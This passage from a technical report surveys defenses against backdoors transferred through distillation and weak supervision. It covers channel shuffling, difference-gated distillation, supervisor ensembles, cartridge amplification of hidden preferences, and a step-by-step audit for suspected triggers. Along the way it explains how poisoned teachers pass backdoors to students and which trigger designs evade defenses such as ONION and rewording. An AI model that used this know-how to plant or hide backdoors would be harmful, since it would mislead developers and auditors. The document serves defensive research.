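W2SDefense, by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that the defender can download a clean small model (BERT or GPT-2) from its official source, and has clean training examples and access to the large model's weights. A company whose small screening model was poisoned would need a second, clean small model and a set of requests with verified labels. If it had those from the start, it could have used them to supervise the large model safely. The method is therefore more useful for repairing a large model after someone discovers the problem than for preventing it.

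Clean training data may matter more than a clean teacher. In the FAKD experiments, a poisoned BERT passed no measurable backdoor to a 13-billion-parameter Llama trained on clean data. A small teacher with a well-hidden backdoor might still remove a large student's backdoor if the teacher's trigger is absent from the data, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this. If the data contained the trigger with the attacker's labels, the defender would be carrying out something very close to the FAKD attack.

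### Keeping suspicious images out of the transfer data

Hong and colleagues designed a defense to prevent backdoor transfer when developers distill an image classifier without its original training data. Some methods of generating substitute images can recreate the trigger, so the first part of the defense, the "shuffling vaccine", checks for images that act like triggered ones.

It relies on how a poisoned network processes a trigger. An ordinary image activates many channels in the network's later layers, while a trigger strongly activates only a few. The defender makes a copy $\tilde T$ of the teacher $T$ and shuffles the channels in its last few layers. Shuffling usually ruins the prediction for an ordinary image, but the prediction for a triggered image often survives. The score for an image $x$ is

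$$s(x)=\log D_{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big),$$

and a low score is suspicious. In one test, the score ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one about 98% of the time. Depending on the distillation method, the defender then discourages the generator from making such images or reduces their weight in training.

The second part, "self-retrospection", treats the student after most of its training. It searches for one small change $\delta$ that alters the student's answers on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore it:

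$$\min_\theta\max_\delta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

This search is likely to find a backdoor trigger, because the trigger changes the answer on almost any image. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any clean training data.

The table gives results for three ways of obtaining substitute images. Each cell shows the value without the defense, then with it. The trigger is a small grid pattern in the first row and a watermark in the others.

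| Source of images | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated (ZSKT) | 96.9% → 0.7% | 71.9% → 68.3% |
| Generated (ZSKT) | 93.9% → 22.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| Generated (CMI) | 99.0% → 8.0% | 89.1% → 79.8% |
| Patches of one photograph | 100% → 21.8% | 82.3% → 62.3% |

The defense can greatly reduce the student's accuracy, which fell by 20 points in the last row. Neither part of the defense is reliable alone. Against the watermark, an unselected shuffle reduced ASR only to 57.0% and self-retrospection only to 44.1%, while the two together reduced it to 22.5%.

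Every student was smaller than its teacher. The shuffling test uses only the teacher, so a larger student shouldn't affect it. Self-retrospection would take more compute as the student grew, and it would need changes for language models, because a developer can't adjust a word by a tiny amount the way they can a pixel.

### Replacing suspicious probabilities

Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor transfers through the consistent difference between a teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean prompts. They try to remove that difference before the student trains on it, using a defense called difference-gated distillation.

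The defender first ignores the common words in a prompt $x$, because the method expects the trigger to be rare. A language model helps replace the remaining candidates with synonyms, and the defender checks that the reworded prompt $x^R$ still asks for the same thing. The student writes its answer to the original prompt as usual. At each token, the teacher gives one distribution for the original prompt, $q_k$, and one for the reworded prompt, $q_k^R$. The defender measures how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each with their average $M_k=(q_k+q_k^R)/2$:

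$$s_k=\tfrac12D_{KL}(q_k\,\|\,M_k)+\tfrac12D_{KL}(q_k^R\,\|\,M_k).$$

If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the student trains on the distribution for the reworded prompt:

$$\tilde q_k=\begin{cases}q_k^R & \text{if } s_k>\tau\\ q_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-token example used earlier, the teacher gives "comply" a probability of 80% with the trigger and 5% without it. The score is about 0.33, far above the threshold of 0.0025 that Fu and colleagues recommend. The student therefore learns the 5% even though its own prompt contains the trigger, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. A shift from 5% to 8% scores about 0.002, which is below the threshold, so the student learns the 8%.

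The comparison with other defenses used Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student, with the trigger in 2% of prompts. ONION removes words that make a sentence improbable. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Fine-mixing blends the model's weights with those of a clean model.

| Defense | ASR | FTR | ASR minus FTR |
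|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.17% | 15.83% | 73.33 points |
| Difference-gated distillation | 15.00% | 5.00% | 10.00 points |
| ONION | 30.83% | 21.67% | 9.17 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.83% | 23.33% | 17.50 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.83% | 25.00% | 25.83 points |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.00% | 31.67% | 23.33 points |

ONION left a slightly smaller gap between ASR and FTR than gating did, but its student was less safe both with and without the trigger, so the gap alone would be misleading here. ONION also depends on the trigger looking odd. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on customer reviews, it left an average ASR of about 30% when the trigger was rare characters and 95% when it was a fixed sentence.

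Gating also has a drawback, because a reworded prompt is never a perfect substitute for the original. The next table shows how the threshold affects the backdoor and scores on two tests of ordinary ability, IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Threshold $\tau$ | ASR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
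| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

The researchers could choose 0.0025 because they knew the trigger and could measure ASR. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have only the results in the last two columns, which favor a higher threshold and therefore weaker protection.

The method's main limitation is its assumption that triggers are rare words. It skips common words, which make up the composite triggers of De Muri and colleagues. Those triggers also work through small shifts on many prompts. In the earlier example, one trigger word raised the probability of a French answer from 0.005% to 0.25%, a change that would score below 0.001. Rewording would also fail to remove a trigger based on a topic, since a good synonym keeps the topic.

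Gating changes only the teacher's probabilities, so it could be applied to a student of any size, but the published test used a student the same size as its teacher. A company with a small screening model could apply the same idea to labels by having the model label each request twice, once as written and once reworded. Any request whose label changes would be worth checking by hand.

### Do several weak supervisors help?

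A company might combine the labels of several small models in the hope that the clean ones will outvote a poisoned one. Suppose the poisoned supervisor gives "safe" a probability of 95% on a triggered harmful request and each clean supervisor gives it 5%. If the poisoned supervisor has weight $w$ in the average, the student's label for "safe" is

$$0.95\,w+0.05\,(1-w)=0.05+0.90\,w.$$

The label is 35% with three equally weighted supervisors and 23% with five. A student that learned either value would still reject the request at a 50% threshold, although the trigger would lower its confidence. The trigger would make the student accept the request only if the poisoned supervisor had more than half the weight.

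Weighting all supervisors equally underuses the better ones, so some methods learn the weights. RAVEN (2025) learns them for an ensemble of weak supervisors, and its developers tested it on distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data. There, a poor supervisor makes many mistakes on the new data, so a method can learn to give it less weight. Poisoning is harder to handle because a poisoned supervisor can be excellent on everything except inputs with the trigger.

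Learned weights could make the ensemble easier to poison than a plain average would. Suppose one supervisor labels 85% of ordinary requests correctly and two others each label 80% correctly. The first is poisoned, and 0.5% of requests contain its trigger. If it mislabels all of those, its overall accuracy falls only to 84.6%, so it still looks like the most accurate of the three. A method that gives more weight to more accurate supervisors might give it a weight of 0.6, and the combined label for a triggered request would then be 59% "safe".

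Neither approach helps if the supervisors got the backdoor from the same source, because each would then assign "safe" a probability of about 95%, and any average of those probabilities would also be about 95%. Choosing models from different developers reduces this risk, but those models may have learned from much of the same public text, which could contain the few hundred poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor.

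If the supervisors are independent, their disagreements may be more useful than their average. Clean supervisors will usually disagree about difficult requests. If one supervisor confidently contradicts all the others on a group of easy requests, always in the same direction, those requests would be a good place to look for a trigger. These are predictions from arithmetic, since neither RAVEN's tests nor the averaging experiments of Xu and colleagues included a planted trigger.

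### Amplifying a hidden preference

Training-data filters can miss poison even when they are designed to look for that specific poison, so an auditor may have to examine the model itself. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make a hidden preference easier to see without the auditor needing to know what it is about.

The auditor needs the suspect model's probabilities and the base model it was made from. The auditor freezes the base model and adds a "cartridge", a small block of trainable values that acts like extra text before every prompt. The auditor then trains the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions to make the base model match the suspect's probabilities. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learns the strongest and most consistent ones.

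To see why this can amplify a preference, let $b(x)$ be how much more the suspect model favors words related to its preference than the base model does on an ordinary prompt $x$, and let $b_k(x)$ be the part that a small adapter of capacity $k$ retains. The paper measures amplification by the ratio

$$\text{BCR}(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b_k(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[b(x)]}.$$

In an invented example, the preference adds 3 to the score for "owl" and other changes from fine-tuning subtract 2. The net effect of 1 is too small to show in the model's text. An adapter that keeps the preference but drops the other changes has an effect of 3, so the ratio is 3 and the adapted model may start talking about owls. In one Llama model with a preference for owls, the eight strongest components of the difference contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total change.

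Talaei and colleagues then had Petri, an automated auditor that questions a model over several turns, look for preferences without telling it the subject. The table shows how often Petri found the right preference. In the LoRA and full distillation comparisons, the auditor copied the suspect model without a cartridge.

| Model and preference | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full distillation |
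|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

The researchers took a Llama model with a hidden preference for owls and trained it further on mathematics. A cartridge still let Petri find the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

Small capacity doesn't fully explain the result. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 on the Fanta model, and Petri's success rate never exceeded 47%. They suggest that the cartridge works better because they had planted the preferences with system prompts, which affect a model much as a cartridge does. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on triggered examples may change it differently, and the researchers warn that the amplification may be weaker for backdoors.

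A conditional backdoor also leaves less to amplify. If the suspect model matches its base model on every ordinary prompt, neither a cartridge nor a student trained on those prompts would learn anything about the trigger. A backdoor that slightly changes ordinary answers, such as one that uses the composite triggers of De Muri and colleagues, might be easier to pass on and easier to detect with a cartridge.

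In these experiments, the auditor distilled each suspect model into that model's own base model, so there was no weak teacher or larger student. A company could run the test on its small supervisor before using it, or on the large student afterwards. Testing the supervisor would be cheaper and could keep a backdoor from reaching the student, but it requires the supervisor's original base model, which a supplier may not provide.

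### Auditing a student for a suspected trigger

Once there is a suspected trigger, an auditor can check whether the student responds to it and where that response came from. Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, testing several trigger positions, and training a student without the teacher. For the screening company, their procedure would look like this:

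1. Collect about 120 harmful requests that neither model has trained on. Make eight versions of each: one with the suspected phrase, six with control phrases of similar length, and one unchanged. Choose the controls before seeing any results.
2. Give all the versions to both models and compare their full patterns of answers.
3. Repeat the test with the phrase and the controls at the beginning, middle and end of the request.
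4. Train another copy of the large model on the same requests without the small model, using human labels for the ordinary requests and the attacker's label for the triggered ones. Test it in the same way.

Sumit and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 960 versions, or 7,680 per model. The company could read the probability of "safe" directly, so it would need only 960 inputs for each position. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers resampled whole instructions and kept all versions of each together. Treating several answers to one instruction as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

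The pattern of results affects the repair.

| Result | Likely explanation | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student with the teacher responds | The teacher's other outputs helped it learn | Replace the teacher and retrain |
| Both students respond | The triggered examples were enough | Remove or relabel those examples, then retrain |
| The student responds to controls too | It learned a broader rule | Don't rely on blocking the phrase |
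| The response depends on position | It learned a narrower rule | Test more positions before calling the model safe |

The first two rows can overlap, because a poisoned teacher may also have written the bad labels. To find out whether the teacher caused the backdoor, the company would need to train another student with a clean teacher.

Training another strong student takes more compute than any other step. LoRA would reduce the compute needed, but it can prevent a model from learning a backdoor from a few examples. If the company fully fine-tuned the original student and used LoRA for the comparison student, it might wrongly conclude that the backdoor required the teacher. The company should therefore train both students the same way.

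For a chatbot, the auditor should also use a judge that recognizes the target behavior in any wording, as Mansurov and colleagues did, instead of searching for one exact sentence.

Sumit and colleagues did not test a student larger than its teacher. Nothing in the procedure prevents this, but a strong student may respond to a phrase in more positions or to less obvious variations of it, so the test would need a wider range of controls. Finding a phrase to test is harder. It would be reasonable to start with requests whose labels change after rewording, or on which one supervisor confidently contradicts the others.
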